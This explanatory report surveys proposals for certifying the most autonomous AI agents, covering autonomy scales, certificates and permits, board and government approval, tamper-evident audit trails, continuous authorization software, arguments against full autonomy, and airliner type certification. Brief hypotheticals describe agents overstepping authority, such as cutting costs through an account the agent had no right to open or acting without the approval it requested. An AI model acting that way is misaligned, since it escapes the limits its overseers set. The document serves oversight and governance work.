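# Certifying the highest tier of AI autonomy: government approval, board approval, audit trails and oversight of outcomes

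## The highest tier of autonomy and what it means to certify it

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal, using tools such as software, accounts or machines. For example, an agent with access to a mailbox can send an email, read the reply and move a meeting, while a chatbot might only draft the email for a person to send. Researchers have not agreed on one definition. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare two. OpenAI's stresses that a system accomplishes tasks independently on someone's behalf, and Anthropic's stresses that a language model directs its own process and tool use. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions from computer science and found that all of them include some kind of autonomy.

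Autonomy scales grade AI agents by how much they do alone. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea, which is older than AI agents, to Sheridan and Verplank, whose ten-level scale described the remote control of undersea machines. The car industry has its own levels for driving automation. At the top level of a typical scale for AI agents, the agent carries out a whole mission without a person approving its steps, and people see the results and perhaps a log.

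To certify an agent for the highest tier, an organization other than its developer would have to formally state that the specific system meets written requirements for a specific use. So far, such certificates have only been proposed. Who should issue them, on what evidence, and with what power to revoke them are open questions.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

For certification, autonomy is how much an agent may do without a person's involvement. It is separate from capability, which is what the agent is able to do. For example, an employee may be able to negotiate a contract but still need a manager to sign it.

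Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turned this into a procedure at the oil company ExxonMobil. It uses two five-level scales, one for what a system can do and one for what the company allows it to do. Reviewers first rate the system's capability, which sets a ceiling on its permission. They then ask whether the risk at a given level of permission is acceptable, and choose a lower level if it is not. If even the lowest level is too risky, the system goes back for redesign.

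Two ExxonMobil systems run one level of autonomy below what they are capable of. One finds and repairs holes in a data platform that takes in live readings from drilling sensors. It could do this unsupervised, but the company keeps a supervisor over it because a bad repair can corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks itself, but the company lets it only advise because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once crews have installed it down a well. Zheng and colleagues add that systems need not always run below their capability, and that a less capable system can have more freedom if its job is narrow enough.

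Autonomy and power are also different. An agent that can use only a calculator may run all day in the background without supervision, while an agent with a browser, a code editor and a bank login may stop for instructions at every turn. The calculator agent is more autonomous but much less dangerous. Granting a top-tier certificate is therefore a decision about permission, and the certificate means little unless it lists the tools and environments it covers. Capability tests can rule an agent out of the top tier, but passing them is not sufficient for certification.

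### Five roles for the user

The scale that later work uses most often comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) at the University of Washington. They grade an agent by the role it leaves to its user. To show that autonomy is a design decision, they keep the agent, its tools and the request the same and change only that role. In their running example, the user asks for help researching how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

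At Level 1 the user is an operator who plans the work, opens the browser and picks the sources. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request or completes a line of code. At Level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. For example, the agent might read the reports while the user analyses the data. The user can take over the agent's share at any moment.

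At Level 3 the user is a consultant and can no longer take over the work directly. The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and expertise. The user can comment, pause the agent and ask it to redo a step. At Level 4 the user is an approver, and hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. Feng and colleagues worry that users will rubber-stamp these requests, since people who approve things all day stop reading them. At Level 5 the user is an observer.

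The *TrustX* framework uses these roles to sort agents by risk. Zheng and colleagues praise the roles' clarity but object that they come with no method for judging an agent's capability or the harm that a given level of autonomy might do. The ExxonMobil procedure is an attempt to supply such a method.

### The observer level

A Level 5 agent needs no user involvement and offers no means for it. It plans over long periods and makes every decision itself. When something blocks it, it keeps trying solutions or changes its approach. In the running example, it reads the literature, revises its own plan, downloads government datasets, writes the analysis code and delivers a finished report with figures.

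As an observer, the user keeps only the activity logs and an emergency off-switch that stops everything the agent is doing. If the logs show that the agent has built its analysis on a bad dataset, the user cannot tell it to use another one. The user can only let the agent continue or stop it, and stopping it may leave a half-finished job that is worse than letting it finish. The switch also helps only if the user understands the logs in time to use it. Feng and colleagues leave open how to design both the monitoring tools and the switch.

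They also ask why anyone would build such an agent, and concede that the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases, since small errors compound when nobody corrects them. They make exceptions for material so complex that a person's interventions make the result worse, and for sealed environments where the agent's mistakes cannot affect anything outside. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are stricter about full autonomy, which they define as performing all tasks without oversight or control. They call it undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and its alignment (the match between its behaviour and what people intend) is robust.

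On the Feng scale, a "user" is whoever issues the request, which may be another AI agent, so the observer could itself be software. A certificate that relies on observation would therefore have to specify who or what the observer is.

A certificate would also have to name the scale it uses, because scales define their top level differently. At ExxonMobil's top level, nicknamed "mind off", people write policies and boundaries beforehand and the agent then acts within them without intervention. The top level in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) is for agents that can also delegate bounded authority to subordinates. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) reserves its top level for systems that set their own goals and might modify their own behaviour. Only agents that carry out missions given to them by people are plausible candidates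 for a certificate today. Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, regards agents that set their own goals as a research question and unfit for companies to deploy.

### Certificates, licences and permits

In everyday speech, people confuse several kinds of official document. The standards bodies ISO and IEC define some of the terms in *Conformity assessment* (2020). *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, illustrates them. Licences and operating permits come from ordinary law.

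| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment | Work that shows whether something fulfils stated requirements, such as testing, inspection or audit | A laboratory tests a toy against US rules for children's products |
| Certificate | An outside body's statement that a product, system or person fulfils the requirements | The certification behind an ENERGY STAR label on a refrigerator |
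| Accreditation | An outside body's statement that a tester or certifier is competent and impartial | An accreditation body vouches for the laboratory that tests toys |
| Licence | Legal permission for a person or company to carry on an activity | A driving licence |
| Operating permit | Legal permission to run a particular installation, usually under conditions | The permit for the elevator in an apartment building |

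The most important distinction is between a certificate, which is a finding, and a permit, which is a permission. ISO/IEC note that the assurance a certificate conveys is not in itself a legal guarantee, and many refrigerators are sold without one. An elevator, however, can't open for use without a permit. A regulator, meaning a government body with legal power to approve, restrict or stop a system, can require a certificate before it grants a permit. Certification of the highest tier would need both the finding and the permission to keep an unapproved agent from running.

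Whether a statement counts as certification also depends on who makes it. Under the standard, a company that vouches for its own product issues a declaration. Certification must come from a third party that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. The standard lists consumer-protection regulators as examples of second parties, which act for users, and has no term for a statement that a second party issues. Legal usage is looser, and governments often issue documents called certificates. In practice, it matters most that the developer does not control the body that signs.

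Every certificate also has a scope. For an agent, the natural scope is an operating envelope, meaning written limits on the tasks, tools, places, sums of money and conditions the certificate covers. The issuer can keep the certificate valid by repeating its checks, which ISO/IEC call surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw it.

AIUC-1, a private certificate for AI agents, dates from 2025. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the startup behind it wrote the requirements, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The founders respond that they would bear the losses if a certified agent failed. That gives them a real incentive to be careful, but nobody outside the company checks its tests or its auditors. AIUC-1 also leaves "AI agent" undefined, so a vendor decides which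 system to submit.

### Three bodies called a board

A requirement of "board approval" is just as slippery, because at least three quite different bodies go by the name.

Approval by a company's board of directors means that the company accepts the risk and answers for it. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) uses this sense when it recommends that a board risk committee, internal auditors or an outside assurer independently oversee the people who configure agents, so that the technology department does not judge its own work. Directors can ask their engineers hard questions, but they are not outsiders, so if their company built the agent, their approval is closer to a self-declaration than to a certificate.

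A research review board (in the US, an institutional review board) examines studies on human participants before they begin. It weighs the risk to participants against the expected benefit and checks how the researchers will obtain consent. A hospital might need this approval to test an autonomous agent on patients, but the approval would cover only the study set out in the protocol and would not permit routine use of the agent afterward.

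A professional licensing board, such as a state medical board, decides who may practise a profession and can discipline or suspend practitioners who do it badly. Asking such a board to approve an agent means treating the agent as something like a doctor or nurse, so it would have to meet a standard of practice and could lose its licence.

So "board approval" can mean that a company accepts a risk, that an experiment is ethical, or that a practitioner is fit to work. The meaning determines what board approval adds to government approval. Company directors add a private judgement to the government's public one. But a licensing board is usually part of the state, so a rule that required approval from both the board and a regulator might produce two approvals from the same government.

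### Three demands on the top tier

A demanding certificate for the highest tier would require dual approval, a certified audit trail and oversight of mission outcomes. Dual approval means the agent may operate only if both a government body and a board approve it.

An audit trail is a record of what the system did, when, on whose authority and with what inputs, in a form that others can check. To certify it, someone other than the operator has to vouch that the record is complete and unaltered. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems but does not require them to be tamper-evident (designed so that any later change leaves a trace). An operator could therefore comply with the logging requirement and still be able to alter the record of a failed mission.

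Mission-outcome oversight means supervising an agent by the results of its missions instead of by approving its steps. It suits the observer level, where no one approves individual steps, but an agent can achieve a good result by improper means. For example, an agent told to cut a company's costs could do so by using an account it had no right to open. *Delegation Rights* (2026) therefore argues that certification should test whether an agent finishes its task within authorised limits and leaves a reviewable record, not just whether it finishes. Reviewers also need to be able to check the outcomes. One reason ExxonMobil gave its data-repair system more freedom than its engineering adviser is that reviewers can compare repaired data with the truth but have no independent standard for judging the adviser's conclusions. Where results are slow or ambiguous, outcomes provide little evidence, and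 reviewers have to rely more on the audit trail.

No published scale appears to attach all three demands to its top level. The nearest match is *From A0 to A4*, a blog post by the consultancy CEI America. Its highest level, "Mission Autonomy", calls for independent audits, safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), tightly governed logs and organisational approvals. The post's label for this level includes the word "regulated", but its list of controls does not include government approval. Reavis ties higher autonomy to more senior approval inside a company, up to executives at the second-highest level, and also leaves governments out.

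No government appears to issue such a certificate either, as of December 2026. Existing government measures consist of guidance, logging duties and certificates for other things. Under Singapore's framework for agents, which Hindustan Times described in *Agentic AI gets a rules framework*, organisations should keep people accountable for what their agents do. In the United States, NIST began an initiative in February 2026 to develop voluntary guidelines, according to Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*. The EU will require outside assessment of some high-risk systems, but the deadline for one large group of high-risk rules has moved to December 2027, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. Those rules classify systems mainly by use. In Britain, assessors using a government method examined 72 security claims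 about a product that controls agents' permissions, as Biometric Update reported in *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*. The assessment covers that product, not the agents that use it.

The United Arab Emirates may have come closer than any other state to a government-run audit trail for AI agents. Every agent in its federal government must connect to a "control tower" that logs what the agent does and how it reached its decisions, according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI 'control tower' as agents set to run government services*. The minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, said that about 30 per cent of government services carry too much risk for AI and are excluded for now. *The currency of the future is trust* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, adds that both people and other agents carry out the audits. The system combines mandatory logging with continuous review,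 but the government both runs and audits the agents, and connecting an agent to the tower does not certify it for any level of autonomy.

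## Proposed certificates and approval rules for AI agents

Several proposals describe how an organisation might decide how much autonomy to give an agent, and what evidence it should see first. None has the force of law. Feng and colleagues would have an outside body certify an agent's level of autonomy, while ExxonMobil makes the decision itself. Three papers from 2026 tie an agent's authority to test results or to live conditions. The top level is the hardest case for all of them, because the user can no longer correct the agent, so the organisation has to rely on the evidence instead.

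### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Each certificate covers one combination of model, prompts and tools in one operating environment. The developer keeps it with the agent's metadata (descriptive data that travels with the software), where other developers and agents can read it.

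To get a certificate, the developer gives the issuer a working copy of the agent, set up privately for testing, and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. Modeled on safety cases, it sets out objectives, arguments that the agent meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the conditions under which the arguments hold. The issuer then runs its own private evaluations. If the agent meets the objectives in the case, the issuer grants a certificate for that level. If not, it tells the developer, who can return with a revised agent or case.

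Suppose a travel company wants a Level 4 certificate for a booking agent, under which the customer approves only consequential actions. The company's autonomy case might list those actions (paying, cancelling, sending a passport number) and include logs in which the agent stopped before each one. The issuer would test the agent in situations the company had not prepared for, such as a fee that appears after the customer has approved the price.

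A change to the agent or its surroundings can invalidate the certificate. For example, if the developer adds a tool that can alter a database, the agent should ask for approval at new points. Moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard changes how it and the user divide the work. In either case the developer must repeat the procedure, although the issuer could review a minor update faster. Feng and colleagues don't settle who decides that an update is minor. This matters because developers change their agents often, and a developer who made that decision alone would be certifying part of its own product.

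An autonomy certificate could be issued by a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluator METR, or a company. Feng and colleagues compare a company in this role to Cloudflare, which offers security certificates to websites that meet basic configuration requirements. An agent is harder to check than a website's configuration, which software can check in seconds, because the agent's behaviour depends on what people ask it to do. The certificate would not amount to dual approval by government and a board, since the issuer need not be a government agency and the proposal gives boards no role.

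The certificates would also help developers who combine agents from several companies predict how those agents will behave together. A team of only Level 1 agents would wait for someone to assign the work, while Level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit them.

Feng and colleagues also criticise AI companies' safety frameworks for asking only whether a model can complete a dangerous task alone. They argue that an agent that can earn money after one click of approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval. This is a good point, but it also counts against relying on their own levels, because a Level 4 certificate gives little protection if the user approves everything.

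### Measuring autonomy by adding help

A certificate issuer needs a way to determine an agent's autonomy level. Ordinary benchmarks test agents working alone, which reveals little about how they work with people. Reading the agent's code takes little effort but has the same limitation. Feng and colleagues therefore sketch an "assisted evaluation", in which a user, either a person or another AI system, stands by to help.

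The evaluator first sets a pass mark and runs the agent with no help. If the agent passes, it counts as Level 5. If it fails, the user starts approving and rejecting actions, as at Level 4. If it fails again, the user adds the advice and preferences typical of Level 3, and so on down the scale. The user logs every intervention, and the evaluator uses the log to assign the level at which the agent first passed. An agent that needs constant direction takes five rounds to classify, so the evaluator may start at the level that seems likely and adjust from there.

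The level an agent is certified at depends heavily on the pass mark. An agent might score 80 per cent alone, 91 per cent when a user approves its actions and 96 per cent when the user also gives advice. The same agent would be Level 5 with a pass mark of 75 per cent, Level 4 with 90 per cent and Level 3 with 95 per cent. An issuer would have to fix the pass mark for each kind of task beforehand, because otherwise developers could choose whichever mark gave them the level they wanted.

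A deeper problem is that the test measures how much help an agent needs, while Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far its developer designed it to work without a user. A clumsy agent that never asks for anything might fail every round and get no level, even though nobody would be supervising it in use. A skilled agent that asks for permission, gets no reply and carries on would pass the first round as Level 5, although its developer meant it for Level 4. The second result would at least show an issuer that the agent can act without the approval it asks for. But the procedure mixes skill with design, which the ExxonMobil scales keep separate.

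### A ceiling with nothing above it

At the middle levels, a certificate gives buyers a valuable guarantee that an agent will operate no higher than its stated level. A hospital that buys a Level 3 agent, for example, knows that the agent will consult someone as it works. Feng and colleagues note that a developer could cite this guarantee in a safety case as a reason to expect safe behaviour when the stakes are high.

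A Level 5 certificate would guarantee nothing about an agent's behaviour, because there is no higher level and every agent behaves at Level 5 or below. It would be accurate even if the developer submitted no evidence of how the agent behaves. The developer also couldn't use the autonomy case to support a safety case, since a Level 5 agent consults nobody. The certificate would work best as a warning to buyers that they can't correct the agent in the middle of a task.

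Certifying the top level therefore requires a different claim, made in a safety case, that the agent is safe without help inside a stated operating envelope. The first round of an assisted evaluation helps support this claim because it shows how often the agent succeeds alone, but it doesn't show what happens when the agent fails. An agent that books 98 out of 100 trips correctly and empties the customer's bank account on the other two would still pass a 95 per cent mark.

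The safety case would have to address the worst failures and whether an observer could understand the logs and reach the off-switch in time. Feng and colleagues suggest that agents at Levels 4 and 5 might face more rigorous evaluation of the components that plan far ahead, but they do not design those tests.

### Approval inside a company

The ExxonMobil framework, from July 2026, starts with the company instead of the agent. Zheng and colleagues hold that an agent should never have more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to take responsibility for. Their permission scale runs from A1 to A5, and a failure usually means something different at each level.

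| Level | Nickname | What people do | What a failure usually is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hands on | Call the agent for each task | One error, which the person can correct directly |
| A2 | Instructions on | Ask for advice and do the work themselves | Bad advice that influenced a decision |
| A3 | Eyes on | Supervise work that they can interrupt or reverse | An unwanted action |
| A4 | Mind on | Set goals and limits beforehand and handle exceptions | A flaw in the design or the instructions |
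| A5 | Mind off | Set policies and boundaries beforehand | A gap in governance or accountability |

A5 agents operate across the organisation, and people have no routine way to reverse the agents' actions. Reviewers can consider A5 only for a system at C5, the top of the separate capability scale. A C5 system can run an entire operation, monitor itself and adapt. The examples are a self-running supply chain and an unmanned factory. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

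The company's data-repair agent is a good example of how the decision flowchart works. Reviewers rated it C4, which ruled out A5, then judged the risk at A4 unacceptable and settled on A3.

The agent consists of a supervising agent and four specialists that it passes requests to. Each specialist would rate only C3 alone, but together they reach C4, because a request to find and fix data gaps leads one specialist to find the gap, another to diagnose it and a third to start the repair. An issuer that tested the specialists one at a time would have placed the system a level too low.

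The company refused A4 because it was unwilling to let any agent, however capable, run open-ended jobs unsupervised on a data platform that production depends on. It refused even though the specialists reason in short chains of three or four steps, people can reverse the repairs, and the system keeps a log that nobody can alter. Managers can drop the agent to A2 and later restore it to A3 without rating its capability again. A certificate that could only be valid or withdrawn would not allow this.

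The flowchart's weak point is the question "Is the risk acceptable?" ExxonMobil answers it with its own risk questionnaires, and Zheng and colleagues invite other companies to use their own, so two companies could follow the same flowchart for the same agent and permit different levels of autonomy. ExxonMobil also builds, rates and approves its systems itself, so the result is an internal permission, not a certificate. A regulator could keep most of the procedure but decide for itself whether the risk is acceptable.

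The Cloud Security Alliance, the industry body that Reavis heads, has looked at who inside a company should give approval. Its *Levels of Autonomy* starts from the problem that companies have no common vocabulary for AI autonomy. One company's "AI agent" suggests replies for a person to check, while another's changes live software or moves money. An Alliance control table from March 2026 requires executive authorisation and board oversight for the two highest levels, and advises against using the highest level at all. The paper containing the table is labelled unofficial and AI-assisted, so it is weak evidence of industry opinion. Board oversight is also a looser requirement than board approval, since directors could arguably satisfy it by reading a quarterly report.

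The Alliance's official programme, STAR for AI, doesn't certify autonomy. According to Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* (2026), its levels include self-assessment and a second level that requires an outside body to certify the company under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, point out that this certification covers a company's management system, not any particular agent. A certified company could therefore run an agent that no outsider has tested.

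### Evidence about one agent in one place

In a working draft from September 2026, Mike Hsu and colleagues propose to fill that gap for banks and other financial firms with a "reliability profile" for each agent a firm uses. Hsu, the lead author, was Acting Comptroller of the Currency, the head of the agency that supervises national banks in the United States. The profile covers the whole deployment, including the model version, the software around it, the tools, the login credentials and the name of the person accountable. It serves as an operating envelope that sets out how autonomous the agent is, where it works, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls contain it, and it includes supporting evidence.

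The proposed autonomy scale runs from T0 to T4 and depends partly on who takes over when the agent can't continue. At T3, a person takes over. An agent that monitors trades, for instance, might close low-risk alerts itself but hand over any that involve a restricted security. At T4, nobody approves the agent's actions as they happen. Software blocks any action outside the agent's limits, and when something goes wrong, the agent has to bring itself to a safe state that the firm has already tested. A person is told afterwards. Systems that approve or decline card payments in milliseconds already work this way. T4 is narrower than Level 5 on the Feng scale because its definition includes the limits, which makes it a better candidate for a certificate.

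The scheme also moves an agent up a tier, to T3, if it is configured to wait for approval but the logs show staff accepting every proposal by reflex. Firms can check how carefully staff review proposals by inserting some that contain a significant mistake and counting how many the reviewers catch, while software stops the mistaken actions from taking effect.

An agent's autonomy tier determines only part of its risk. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, largely by how easy they are to reverse. Judged on actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that only reads records is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, though this may not hold if the records are sensitive.

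A profile can rest on the firm's own documents, its own tests, or tests by a qualified independent assessor. Evidence may be stronger for some parts of the profile than for others, so the part with the weakest evidence determines the overall rating. Only a profile based on independent tests resembles certification in the ISO/IEC sense. Directors and bank supervisors could use its findings to decide what to allow, but the profile itself doesn't authorise anything. Supervisors in the United States have little else to work with, because the federal banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on managing model risk.

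Certifying agents one at a time is hard when there are so many of them. At the bank BNY, 20,000 employees are building agents on a single platform. Hsu and colleagues propose that an assessor examine the platform once and confirm a ceiling that its software enforces on every agent. Each agent would then need only a light profile. But a single breach of the ceiling would void the profiles of all the agents on the platform.

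### Letting the tests decide

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a certificate with a verdict that software enforces. At its highest autonomy level, which comes close to mission-outcome oversight, the agent works alone within its envelope and reports the outcome afterwards. The paper's example of an envelope is for an agent one level lower that looks for money laundering. This agent may flag customers and file reports to the authorities, but it may not approve loans and must never tell customers that it has reported them.

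Software generates the tests from a structured description of the industry's rules. For each rule, it creates at least one case in which the agent should apply the rule and another in which the agent should detect a violation. If banks must report transactions above $10,000, for instance, there are also cases just above and just below that sum. Another AI model judges the answers. An agent that passes at least 95 per cent of the tests is approved for deployment, one that passes between 80 and 95 per cent needs an authorised person's approval, and one that passes less than 80 per cent cannot be deployed. A change to the code, the model or the description of the rules voids the certificate.

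A trial at a Vietnamese bank shows why such tests are worth running. The bank had an agent screen new customers without letting it make real decisions. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty setting stripped the accents from Vietnamese names. Under Vietnamese law, the bank, not the vendor, would have been liable for the missed matches.

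The pilot study, however, offers little support for relying on the certificate. The design requires tests that cover 95 per cent of the applicable rules. In the main experiment, the tests covered 48 per cent of a checklist of 125 legal requirements. A rival method built around invented user types covered only 33 per cent, but the design did not do significantly better than giving a model only the agent's role and industry and asking it for tests. When the researchers planted faults in agents, the tests caught 40 per cent of them. No agent in the pilot reached the mark for approval. Tuan and Sanyal disclose these results and describe the 95 and 80 per cent marks as illustrative. Tuan also founded the company that develops the platform, so an independent trial would be stronger evidence.

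Even with better tests, a top-tier verdict should not rest on an average score, because an agent could pass 95 per cent of its scenarios and still fail every one that concerned sanctions. Hsu and colleagues avoid this by setting minimum requirements, which they call floors. An agent that fails a critical floor gets no profile, however high its average. At the highest tier, floors matter more than a high pass mark because no user is there to catch rare failures.

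### Authority that moves with conditions

Tests also go out of date when an agent's environment changes, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose a firm tests a trading agent in calm markets and then lets it trade alone. If prices begin to swing wildly, the test results no longer apply, but a certificate that ends only when someone changes the agent's model, tools or credentials would remain valid.

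*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* describes software that would respond to this. Someone with authority over the agent first sets a ceiling on what it may do. The software then tracks which evidence still applies and adjusts the agent's authority to match, up to that ceiling. In the turbulent market, it might lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval for each trade or restrict the agent to giving advice. When the evidence applies again, the agent can recover its authority.

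An agent's authority might shrink while an order it placed with full authority waits in a queue. The software therefore numbers each state of authority. If the order carries number 41 and the current state is number 42, a checkpoint rejects the order just before it reaches the market, and the agent has to seek authorisation again. The published tests cover one trading setup with a simulated broker. They show that the mechanism can work in that setting but don't establish that it prevents harm elsewhere.

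The idea works well with a certificate. A regulator and a board could approve the agent's maximum autonomy, and the software could hold the agent below that level whenever conditions differed from those tested. But whoever controlled the software and the evidence it relies on would control how much authority the agent actually had, so the approval would have to cover the software and the evidence too.

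### The case against building them

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, oppose building the agents that a top-tier certificate would approve. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed*, they argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, and they favour agents that leave people with some control. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported a massive Soviet missile attack. People discovered the error by checking the report against other warning systems.

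They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. This makes certification especially difficult, because an operating envelope lists the tools an agent may use, and nobody can list the tools of an agent that makes new ones.

Supporters of certification can reply that T4 agents are a different kind of system, because software confines them to actions that someone has listed and tested. They can also question how much protection a human supervisor provides. Hsu and colleagues cite decades of research showing that people who supervise competent machines tend to become slow and disengaged and to approve by reflex. They conclude that a well-built T4 system with a tested safe state may be safer than a T3 system whose human fallback is unreliable.

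The reply is persuasive where a safe state exists. A payment system in trouble can decline the card, which annoys the customer but does little other damage. The reply is much weaker for an agent halfway through reorganising a company's accounts, because stopping might be as harmful as continuing. Hsu and colleagues also offer no data comparing T3 and T4 systems in use. And the people who caught the 1980 alarm had a second source of information, which a bored approver lacks. Removing a human approver matters little if that person only clicks "yes", but a great deal if they can check the agent against independent evidence.

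Much of the remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof. A certifier can share the presumption of Mitchell and colleagues, refuse certification by default, and make exceptions only for agents whose developers can show what happens when the agents fail. On present evidence, a strict certifier could consider a card-fraud system with fixed rules and a tested way to stop it, but would have to reject an agent that writes its own tools.

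## Airliners: type certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators already bar a new model of airliner from carrying passengers until its manufacturer has shown them what happens when parts of it fail and they have accepted the evidence. Few regimes for certifying machines are as old or as detailed, but this one failed badly in 2018 and 2019, when two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other.

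### Five approvals for one flight

In the United States the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An airline flight there depends on five kinds of approval.

| Approval | What it covers | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | A design | Does the design comply with the safety rules? |
| Production certificate | A manufacturer | Can this company build copies that match the design? |
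| Airworthiness certificate | One aircraft | Does this aircraft match the design, and is it safe to operate? |
| Operator certificate | An airline | Can this company run flights, maintenance and training safely? |
| Crew licence | One person | Is this pilot fit to fly this kind of aircraft? |

When people say that the FAA "certified" an airliner, they usually mean that it issued a type certificate, which is a finding about the design. A type certificate does not authorise anyone to fly, as GlobalSpec's *Airworthiness* points out. That takes an airworthiness certificate, which is closer to a permit. The FAA also grants production certificates to manufacturers after auditing their quality systems. According to FAA's *Production Certificates*, the holder can then obtain airworthiness certificates for the aircraft it builds without proving the design again. Pilots must also meet published standards,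 which the FAA wrote into its regulations in 2024, as FAA's *Airman Certification Standards and Practical Test Standards for Airmen* (2024) records.

AI agents raise most of the same questions, and the proposals for certifying them tend to answer only one or two. The autonomy certificate that Feng and colleagues propose is roughly a type certificate for one setting. It gives no assurance that the company running the agent is competent to run it. The production question still matters for software, even though copies are identical, because a customer needs to know that the model running today is the one the certifier tested.

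### How rare a failure has to be

The central safety rule for large airliners is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. It requires the manufacturer to identify the ways the aircraft's systems could fail, sort them by severity, and show that the worse ones are rarer. The rule uses terms such as "extremely improbable", and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is guidance and not law, gives numerical values for them.

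| Severity | Typical effect | How often it may happen | Highest average probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Once or more in the life of each aircraft | 1 in 1,000 (for reference only) |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Several times across a number of aircraft | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few deaths | A few times across all aircraft of the type | 1 in 10 million |
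| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Never, across all aircraft of the type | 1 in a billion |

A separate requirement is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

The limit of 1 in a billion comes from rough estimates. In the 1960s, when British regulators were certifying Concorde, they estimated that airliners had about one severe accident per million flight hours and that faulty systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of 1 in 10 million flight hours for accidents caused by systems. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided the limit equally among them, which gave 1 in a billion for each. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011), a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, describes another way to reach the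 same figure. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10 million hours. With a hundred possible catastrophic failures at 1 in a billion each, the whole fleet would have about one in its lifetime, on average. Rushby adds that recent types have production runs in the thousands and fly more hours.

The FAA has kept the 1-in-a-billion figure because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. It also tells manufacturers not to rely on the figure alone. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a calculation that puts its probability at 1 in a billion does not satisfy the rule.

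Engineers could not demonstrate such a rate by flying test aircraft, so they calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If a main device fails once in a million hours, and its backup is broken without anyone knowing for a thousandth of the time, the chance of losing both is 1 in a billion per hour. Until recently, American rules did not stop the FAA from certifying an aircraft that could be brought down by a hidden failure and one further failure. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), an amendment made that August, limits how likely such combinations may be.

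The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. A fire or a mechanic's repeated mistake could disable both devices at once, so the guidance calls for separate studies of common causes.

A safety analysis can also understate the danger of a failure if its assumptions about pilots are too optimistic. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability that a crew will make a mistake. Instead, the manufacturer has to check that a warning appears, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. If so, the analysis may assume that the crew's action succeeds.

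### Software that matches its requirements

Modern aircraft systems have too many possible states to test every one, so the FAA accepts "development assurance", evidence that the developers worked in a way that leaves few errors. The usual standard for software is DO-178C, from the industry body RTCA. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts this standard without requiring it, but a company that chooses it must follow it in full.

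The standard grades software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to Level E, where it would have no effect on safety. Higher levels require more work. Rushby counted the objectives in the previous edition, DO-178B, and found 66 for Level A, 65 for B, 57 for C and 28 for D. People outside the development team must do some of the checks.

Traceability is central to the method. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that at Level A it runs in both directions through four layers: system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level requirements and source code. An inspector can trace any requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and can trace any piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it, which exposes code that no requirement calls for.

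Level A also demands a strict form of test coverage. For example, software might be required to push an aircraft's nose down only when three conditions are true: the nose is too high, the wing flaps are up and the autopilot is off. The tests must show that each condition independently affects the result. One test makes all three true, and the nose goes down. Three more tests each make one condition false, and the nose stays where it is. Developers derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. Rushby notes that this forces them to write very detailed requirements, because vague ones would not generate tests for every branch.

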